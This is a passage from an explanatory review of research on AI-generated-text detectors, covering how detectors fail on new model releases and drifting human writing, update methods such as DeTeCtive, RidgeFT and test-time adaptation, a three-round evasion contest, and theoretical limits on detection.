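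The miss rate also varied by subject. Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

These miss rates aren't directly comparable with those of the researchers' own detectors, because Pangram's FPR was about 50 times lower. A looser threshold would presumably have caught more AI text. Such results also go out of date quickly. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, before the paper came out.

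### Word frequencies as a warning sign

An owner who can't retrain a detector at every release needs to know which releases require retraining. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing how often the new model and earlier ones use each word. If two models use words with similar frequency, a detector trained on one is more likely to work on the other.

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let $P$ and $Q$ be the word frequencies in text from two model versions, and let $M$ be their average. Then

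$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

where $w$ runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two versions have no words in common. Suppose there were only two words, "shows" and "reveals". One version uses "shows" 75% of the time, and the other uses it 25% of the time. The average is 50%, and the JSD is about 0.19.

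For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers compared the JSD with the average TPR of the two detectors, each tested on the other's version. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detection was usually worse when the vocabularies differed more. It was still −0.80 after they adjusted for the time between releases, the vendor and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also had the largest JSDs from their nearest predecessors.

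To use this as a signal, the detector's owner would have the new model rewrite a set of texts, count the words and compute the JSD from each model version in the training data. A large distance from all of them would suggest that the detector needs new training text. The owner wouldn't need to know the model's size or design, which companies often keep secret.

But anyone who has collected those rewrites can run the detector on them and count how many it misses, which is a more direct test and takes little extra effort. The JSD is more useful for explaining a failure, or for choosing which earlier model's text might substitute for the new model's.

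The researchers give no cut-off above which an owner should retrain, and two collapses are too few to set one. The correlation was weaker with the other two prompts, at −0.66 and −0.73. The JSD between two versions is the same in both directions, so it can't show that a detector trained on the first works better on the second than the reverse. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since models that choose different words probably differ in other ways too. Retraining once the signal appears may not fully solve the problem, as the pooled detector's results on Muse-Glimmer show.

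### Why detectors forget

The safest update is to retrain on all the old and new text, but this takes time, and the detector's owner may no longer have the old text or a licence to use it. Fine-tuning on only the new text is faster but can make the detector less accurate on text from earlier generators, which is called forgetting.

Forgetting happens because a detector uses the same weights for every generator. Suppose certain weights help it recognise phrases common in GPT-4 text. If the new training set contains no GPT-4 text, weakening this ability does not increase the training loss, and updates may adapt those weights to recognise a newer model instead. The failure of GPT-5.6 detectors on GPT-4 suggests how a detector could perform if its owner kept fine-tuning it only on the latest release, although those detectors had never trained on GPT-4 and so had not forgotten it.

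One way to limit forgetting is to keep most of the detector's weights fixed after initial training. The encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, stays the same, and each update changes only how the detector uses those numbers to classify the text.

### Adding entries to a reference database

*DeTeCtive* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each language model as an author with its own style. It trains an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers, to give similar lists to texts by the same model. The training also places texts by models from the same company closer to each other than to texts by other companies' models, and all AI texts closer to each other than to human ones.

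After training, the encoder converts the labelled texts into lists of numbers and stores them in a database. To classify a new text, the detector finds the most similar entries and labels the text AI-written if most of them are. To cover a new generator, the owner runs some of its texts through the encoder and stores the results. No weights change and the old entries remain, so this kind of update can't cause forgetting in the usual sense.

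The team tested this on *MAGE*, leaving out one model family or one genre at a time. They first used a database without the omitted texts, then added those texts to it without retraining the encoder. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Left out of training | Database | AI texts caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model family | Original | 90.5 | 6.1 |
| One model family | Missing texts added | 93.4 | 7.3 |
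| One genre | Original | 97.0 | 31.8 |
| One genre | Missing texts added | 95.2 | 15.9 |

Extending the database raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts left unflagged, from 92.19% to 93.03% for unseen model families and from 82.60% to 89.63% for unseen genres. The gain for genres came from halving the false positives, because the database now included human writing in those genres. Adding a new model family helped the detector catch more AI text but also slightly raised the false positive rate, probably because some human texts now had new AI entries among their nearest neighbours.

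Both FPRs are still far too high for most uses, and Guo and colleagues don't report the TPR at 1% FPR. To get the figures for the enlarged database, they added all the available training texts from the missing family or genre, often many thousands. They found that smaller additions helped too, especially for genres.

The gain for unseen families was small partly because the encoder already performed well on most of them. Before the team added any texts, it detected at least 93.9% of AI texts from five of the seven families, but only 79.9% from FLAN-T5 and 76.3% from OpenAI.

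### Updating a detector from stored sums

A database grows with every text added to it. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RidgeFT, that stores only sums instead. Like the detectors that Liu and colleagues studied, RidgeFT identifies a text's source as either a person or a particular generator.

RidgeFT trains an encoder on the sources available at the start, then freezes it. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. RidgeFT reduces the variation in these numbers that is unrelated to the source, such as variation from topic and length, and expands them into 4,096 features using a fixed random formula. Finally, ridge regression chooses a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the correct label, with a penalty for large weights.

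With a single feature, the formula for the weight is

$$w = \frac{\sum z\,y}{\sum z^2 + \lambda}$$

where $z$ is a text's feature, $y$ its label (1 for a given generator and 0 for any other source) and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Take one text with $z=2$ and $y=1$, another with $z=1$ and $y=0$, and set $\lambda=1$. The sums are 2 and 5, so the weight is 2/6, or 0.33. If a third text arrives with $z=3$ and $y=0$, the sums become 2 and 14 and the weight becomes 2/15, or 0.13. The calculation needs the old sums but not the old texts, and it gives the same answer as starting again with all three.

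With 4,096 features, the sums become large tables, and RidgeFT keeps a separate set for each source. This also lets it give each source a similar influence, so that a new generator with few texts isn't outweighed by the older ones. The stored data for six sources takes up 782 MiB, but compression reduced this to 46 MiB with no loss of accuracy.

The update method RidgeFT added a generator in a few seconds, while retraining a DeBERTa model on some 94,000 old and new texts took about 50 minutes. The test used academic and social-media texts, starting with five sources and adding a sixth. RidgeFT had an average F1 of 0.902 on the original sources and 0.804 on the new one. The best of the other update methods scored 0.107 lower on the new source, even though some of those methods could also train on stored examples of the old text.

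Those other methods did much better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same academic texts. With RoBERTa and one new generator, iCaRL averaged 0.846 across the three fields, compared with 0.663 in the earlier experiment. The earlier experiment's very cautious update, rather than unavoidable forgetting, therefore probably caused much of its loss.

### How long a frozen encoder lasts

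Sun and colleagues also added several generators in order of release. They trained the encoder on text from humans, Llama-1, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, then froze it. The table shows F1 after each addition.

| Generator added | All sources so far | Original four sources | Newest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.956 | – |
| Mixtral | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| Moonshot | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.780 |
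| GPT-4o mini | 0.833 | 0.906 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.795 | 0.888 | 0.702 |

The original sources were still recognised fairly well, and some decline was to be expected because there were more generators to confuse them with. Newer generators were harder to recognise, probably because the encoder had learned features that distinguished 2023 models. If the encoder does not capture a pattern that sets a new model apart, no later calculation can recover it. In a longer test, F1 fell from 0.965 with six sources to 0.779 with 18. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the encoder periodically and using the low-compute updates in between.

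All the generators in the table date from July 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how RidgeFT would handle a break like the one at GPT-5. Paraphrasing the AI texts with DIPPER also cut the share that RidgeFT attributed to the right generator from 89.6% to 26.4%. Training the encoder on paraphrases before freezing it raised this share to 60.4%.

Many of RidgeFT's errors, such as confusing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini, would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a person wrote a text. But it also attributed between 2% and 5% of human texts to a language model, so anyone using it to accuse writers would need a stricter threshold.

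## What if the new text has no labels, or its authors adapt to the detector?

A detector can learn from unlabelled texts if it has many of them and the AI texts among them are alike. In an experiment where AI text was repeatedly changed to avoid detection, a detector retrained on labelled text from earlier rounds caught 49.2% of AI sentences in the last round, while one that learned from an unlabelled batch of the new text caught 99%. Both wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. In tests on new genres, detectors that learned from unlabelled text sometimes flagged most human texts.

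### Why the detector's owner is a step behind

The owner of a public detector rarely knows who wrote the texts that people submit, so they can't simply add those texts to the training set. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) argues that timing makes this worse. To retrain a detector, the owner has to notice a new kind of AI text, collect and label examples, train on them and release the result. Until then the detector stays fixed, and anyone who can see its verdicts can keep revising an AI text until it passes. Once a better detector is released, the evader can do the same with that one.

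The detector's owner is what game theory calls a Stackelberg leader, a player who has to commit to a move before the opponent chooses. New language models and changes in human writing cause a similar delay even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, which updates the detector on the unlabelled texts it has to classify, so that it adapts after the writers do. The method relies on many people using the same few language models and rewriting tools, so that a large set of submissions contains many AI texts with the same patterns. They give the example of two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained the words "sincerely apologize", which suggested that students had used AI to write their apologies too, though the phrase in a single reply would not have shown this.

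### How a detector can learn from unlabelled text

Suppose a university has thousands of essays from before chatbots existed and receives 1,000 new ones. People wrote 400 of the new essays and a new language model wrote 600, but the university doesn't know this. It considers only detectors that classify all the old essays as human. If students still write as they used to, any such detector will also classify the 400 new human essays as human.

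One detector also classifies 250 of the AI essays as human, which brings its total to 650 new essays classified as human. Another makes no such mistakes, so its total is 400. The university can't tell which verdicts are wrong, but it can compare these totals, and the detector with the lower total is better.

Let $\pi$ be the share of human texts in the batch and $q$ the share of AI texts that the detector lets through. The share of the batch that it classifies as human is then

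$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,q$$

Since $\pi$ is the same for every detector, the one with the lowest total also has the lowest $q$, even if $\pi$ is unknown. This guarantee assumes that the human texts in the batch are like the labelled ones, that some detector can separate human from AI text perfectly, and that there is unlimited text to learn from. In practice these conditions hold only roughly.

Comparing every possible detector would be impossible, so Ren and colleagues use an existing training method that repeats four steps:

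1. The detector scores the labelled human texts and the unlabelled batch by how human they look.
2. The method estimates how much of the batch is human. If 20% of the labelled texts but only 8% of the batch score above some very high value, and no AI text scores that high, then 8/20 of the batch, or 40%, is human.
3. It sets aside the 40% of the batch that looks most human and provisionally labels the rest "AI".
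4. The detector trains on the labelled human texts and the provisional AI texts.

The labelled texts can be AI-written instead of human, which helps when human writing has changed. Another version adds labelled texts of the other kind from an earlier period or an older generator. The team built both its adaptive and ordinary detectors from DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the unlabelled text. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

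### ConDA, an earlier attempt

Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *ConDA*, had already combined labelled text from one generator with unlabelled text from another. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on news articles to classify the labelled ones correctly, to give each article and a copy with some words replaced by synonyms similar internal representations, and to bring the average representations of the labelled and unlabelled articles close together. The last aim, like gradient reversal, is meant to make the detector rely less on features specific to one generator.

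The team tested all 30 pairings of six generators. On text from the new, unlabelled generator, an ordinary detector trained only on the labelled generator averaged an F1 score of 59.4, while ConDA averaged 78.8. A detector trained on labelled text from the new generator averaged 92.8. The gains varied widely. With Grover-Mega as the labelled generator, ConDA raised F1 from 22 to 99 on text from CTRL, another early model, but only from 4 to 27 on text from Facebook's FAIR_wmt19 model. In three pairs, ConDA lowered the score by four or five points.

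The paper's abstract describes ConDA as within 0.8% of a fully supervised detector. That figure matches the gap in average AUROC when ConDA uses the best labelled generator for each new generator. An owner with no labels for the new text wouldn't know which labelled generator was best. On ChatGPT's news articles, the AUROC was 0.877 with the best of the six and 0.626 with the worst.

ConDA was designed for a single new generator whose unlabelled text is available during development. It adapted well when Ren and colleagues retrained it on a batch of text from each new generator, but it did poorly on generators that appeared in neither the labelled text nor the batch. A detector can therefore adapt to a new generator without labels, but it still needs text from that generator.

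### A contest over three rounds

To test the timing argument, Ren and colleagues took research abstracts posted on arXiv in 2020, had an open OpenAI model write a mirror of each, and split both sets into sentences. In each of three rounds, an evader found a way to rewrite AI text that usually got past the latest detector. The ordinary detector had trained on labelled AI text from all earlier rounds. The adaptive detector used labelled human text and could also learn from an unlabelled batch containing the newest rewrites before classifying other sentences of the same kind.

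In the last round, the ordinary detector caught 49.2% of AI sentences and the adaptive one 99%. Their balanced accuracies were 69.3% and 94.4%. Since this measure averages the results for AI and human text, the share of human sentences left unflagged was

$$2\times 69.3 - 49.2 = 89.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad 2\times 94.4 - 99 = 89.8\%$$

so the FPRs were 10.6% and 10.2%. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the adaptive detector didn't catch more AI text merely by flagging more of everything.

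The comparison with Pangram's commercial detector is less even. Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of rewritten ones, counting a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a catch. The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the rewritten text. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% on the rewritten text implies that it flagged none of the human abstracts, so it might have caught more with a looser threshold. Pangram also judged whole abstracts, because it is not reliable on single sentences.

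These results seem to conflict with DAMAGE, which concluded that training on some rewriting tools protects a detector against others. Ren and colleagues agree that retraining helped. The evader needed 10 attempts to get past Pangram at the start, then 15 for the ordinary detector in the second round and 35 in the third, but still succeeded every time. A detector may well withstand an unfamiliar tool that doesn't use its verdicts, yet fail against someone who keeps adapting to them.

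The evader could also defeat the adaptive detector when the detector had no batch of the new text to learn from. The detector's 99% therefore shows how much it gains by seeing the new text before judging it, and the experiment always let it update after the evader had acted. An evader who could test texts on the updated detector might adapt again. Ren and colleagues think a constantly changing detector would be harder to evade, but they did not test this.

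They checked whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals by having GPT-5.5 rate 100 abstracts from each set. Most sets preserved the content well. Omissions and invented details were more common in the rewrites aimed at the adaptive detector in the last round, so evading it may have lowered their quality somewhat. The ratings had little connection with the detectors' scores for how human the texts seemed, so such errors don't explain the evasion.

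Retraining for every batch may not be necessary. The team also tried test-time training, in which a detector first learns both to classify text and to guess hidden words. When new text arrives, the detector trains only on the word-guessing task, which needs no labels. This changes the part of the model that both tasks share, so the classifier adapts too. The method worked well on a stream of human and rewritten AI text, with updates on as few as two abstracts at a time.

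### New models and the gap before an update

The same approach worked when the only change was which model wrote the AI text. In tests with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary detectors almost always caught more than 89% of sentences from the model they had trained on, but often caught far fewer from other models. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Given an unlabelled batch in which half the sentences came from the new model, the adaptive detectors did about as well as detectors trained on labelled text from that model.

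The drop was smaller between versions of Gemini, which fits the earlier evidence that including a closely related generator in the training set helps. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training, did worse than guessing on GPT-5.5's abstracts, with an AUROC below 0.5.

Commercial detectors can also miss text from new models. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it write counterparts to 100 human abstracts from 2010. Pangram 3.2 flagged only 34.0% of these counterparts as AI-generated or AI-assisted. It was nearly perfect on text from older models and flagged none of the human abstracts.

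In Pangram's own test, however, the detector flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples, or 99.5%, without training on the new model. Masrour (2026) reported this result in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* a day after the release. The small number of abstracts can't explain the gap, since the margin of error on 34% of 100 texts is only about nine points either way. Ren and colleagues suggest that their texts may have been shorter and their prompts less like those in Pangram's training data. Pangram made its samples with its usual system for generating AI text, so they were probably closer to the detector's training data.

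When Pangram (2026) released an update on 13 May, it acknowledged that its detector had recently been misclassifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold one on Claude Opus 4.7, but did not define the measure. Ren and colleagues repeated their test with the updated detector and found that it did much better on GPT-5.4. Retraining therefore worked, but the update came almost ten weeks after GPT-5.4 did.

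*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the update, reports a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 AI-written academic texts. Yet in the study of 23 model versions, this generation of the detector missed most abstracts by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model. A detector that misses few texts from current models may therefore still miss many from the next one.

### Human writing changes too

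Text from a new language model is easy to obtain and label, since anyone with access to the model can generate it. New text that is certainly human is much harder to find, because almost any text written since late 2022 could be partly AI-generated. Using a detector to pick out the human texts would build its mistakes into the next detector.

Detectors therefore rely on old human writing. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with companies in the field, say the only known solution is to pay people to write and make sure they don't use AI. This is expensive, especially for academic researchers, and people may write differently when they are paid. People may also pick up phrases from AI text they read, which would make human writing look more like AI text.

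Since nobody has a reliable set of recent human texts, Ren and colleagues measured the problem on an earlier period. They assumed for the test that chatbots had become common after 2010, and trained an ordinary detector using human abstracts from that year only. They tested it on human abstracts from each even-numbered year up to 2020. The share of human sentences it left unflagged fell from 85.9% to 73.4%.

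The adaptive detectors used AI text as their labelled data, because a detector's owner can always generate more of it. They learned about recent human writing from an unlabelled mixture. The table gives the FPR on single sentences, in percent.

| Detector | 2010 abstracts | 2020 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with human text from 2010 | 14.1 | 26.6 |
| Adaptive, with no labelled human text | 9.8 | 10.2 |
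| Adaptive, with labelled human text from 2010 | 8.9 | 14.1 |

The ordinary detector's FPR nearly doubled in ten years, while that of the adaptive detector without labelled human text hardly changed. Giving an adaptive detector the old human text brought back part of the increase, perhaps because that text kept biasing the detector towards the style of 2010.

Some of the change may come from subject matter rather than style, since the mix of fields on arXiv has shifted over the years. But a detector's owner would have to deal with both kinds of change.

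Drift can also distort estimates of how common AI writing is. A widely used method by Liang and colleagues estimates the share of AI-written sentences in a collection from word frequencies. Using data from 2010, it put the share at 2.3% for human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% for those from 2020, when the true figure was presumably near zero. Ordinary detectors trained on 2020 data estimated a rise in AI use in later abstracts more than three times as large as the adaptive detector did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, so a large and varied training set may be enough to cope with the drift so far, though the true amount of AI use in the later abstracts is unknown.

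### What adaptation needs, and where it weakens

Test-time adaptation needs many texts with something in common, which a journal or a large university may have. In the three-round contest, the adaptive detector trained on 4,000 labelled human abstracts and an unlabelled set, drawn from another 4,000, in which 75% of the sentences were AI-written. All the rewritten text in a round came from one or a few methods, which probably made the AI sentences more alike than they would be in submissions from people who use many different tools.

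Ren and colleagues also varied how much AI text they mixed with 5,000 human sentences, and found that fairly little was enough for good detection. In that analysis they report how much of the AI text the detector caught, but the danger with a mostly human batch is that human text gets flagged as AI. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, but the method estimates that 100 are. It will then provisionally label 100 texts "AI", and at least half of those will be human.

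Most of the results are also for single sentences at a threshold of 0.5, with no TPR at 1% FPR. An FPR of 10% per sentence would be useless for judging whole abstracts if one flagged sentence were enough. A human abstract in the 2020 sample had about seven sentences, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

$$1-0.9^{7}\approx 0.52$$

Combining the scores of all the sentences would work much better, but the study doesn't report how well the contest's adaptive detector would perform this way at a low FPR.

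In tests on whole texts from the RAID benchmark, adaptation helped much more with unseen generators than with altered text. Ordinary detectors already handled most of RAID's fixed alterations, and adaptation usually made them slightly worse at catching altered AI text. The exception was text with lookalike characters, where the share caught rose from 60% to 100%. For unseen generators, a detector trained on text from MPT, an open model, caught 42% of texts from MPT's chat version, while an adaptive detector caught 99%. But the FPR also rose, from 3% to 13%. The adaptive detector's AUROC was close to 1, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly but its threshold was in the wrong place.

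New genres caused the most trouble. The table shows FPRs in percent at a threshold of 0.5, and AUROCs.

| Old genre → new genre | Ordinary FPR | Adaptive FPR | Ordinary AUROC | Adaptive AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts → news | 87 | 86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Books → abstracts | 76 | 33 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| News → recipes | 90 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Reddit → reviews | 88 | 34 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Reviews → Reddit | 89 | 87 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

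Adaptation improved the ranking every time, but even at best the adapted detector still flagged a third of human texts. The design of the test may partly explain this. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unlabelled batch combined AI text from the new genre with human text from the old one, so a detector could learn to treat the new genre itself as a sign of AI. A real batch would also include human writing in the new genre, but the method might mistake that writing for a new kind of AI text because it would differ from the labelled human text.

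Similar confusion could arise if human and AI writing changed at once, which the study didn't test. Somebody could also submit misleading texts to spoil the adaptation. When the labelled texts were all AI-written, as in the test of human drift, the adaptive detector was worse than an ordinary one at catching AI text. Ren and colleagues suggest that a good detector may need some labelled human writing.

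### Could AI text become impossible to detect?

No way of training a detector helps if people and language models write the same texts equally often. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far they are from this. For any set of texts $S$, let $H(S)$ be the chance that a random human text belongs to it and $A(S)$ the chance that a random AI text does. TV is the largest possible gap between the two:

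$$\text{TV} = \max_S\,\big|H(S)-A(S)\big|$$

It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Ren and colleagues show that it sets a ceiling for any detector. Let $S$ be the texts that a detector classifies as human. It is right about a share $H(S)$ of human texts and $1-A(S)$ of AI texts, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{H(S)+1-A(S)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

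Suppose TV is 0.2 and the set with the largest gap contains 60% of human texts and 40% of AI texts. A detector that labels the texts in this set as human and all others as AI correctly classifies 60% of each kind. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 60%, the highest any detector can achieve. The TPR also can't exceed the FPR by more than TV, so at 1% FPR the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of AI texts.

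Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" concludes that detection will become less reliable as language models get better at imitating people.

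This conclusion depends on TV falling. There are too many possible texts to measure it directly in practice, so Sadasivan and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they used small networks trained on artificial text, where they could calculate TV exactly. In the other, they took four sizes of GPT-2, sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the resulting patterns. In both, TV fell as the models grew. But developers trained GPT-2 only to predict text, whereas they tune chatbots further to give helpful answers, so a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily write more like an ordinary person.

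Ren and colleagues' results suggest that AI writing was still far from this limit. They reached a balanced accuracy of 94.4% on single sentences rewritten to avoid detection, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.89. The ordinary detector therefore probably scored 69.3% on rewritten text because it had not learned the differences that were there. This applies only to one kind of writing and the rewriting methods in that experiment. They consider it an open question whether human and AI writing will eventually converge.

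Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the ceiling applies to a verdict on one text. A social media account may contain hundreds of posts, and if one source wrote them all, small differences add up. They show that the TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows, unless the two kinds of writing are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly in proportion to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is measured between single texts, so halving it roughly quadruples the number.

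In one of their experiments, judging two texts from the same source together instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The theory describes the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities that a person and a language model would write each text. That detector would need more texts if they depended on one another, as posts on a single topic might.

A batch for test-time adaptation, by contrast, mixes texts by many authors. Adapting to it can help a detector recognize new AI writing and bring its accuracy closer to the ceiling, but it can't raise the ceiling, because each verdict still rests on one text. If chatbots came to write like students, a detector that had adapted to a thousand essays by different students still couldn't reliably judge any single essay.
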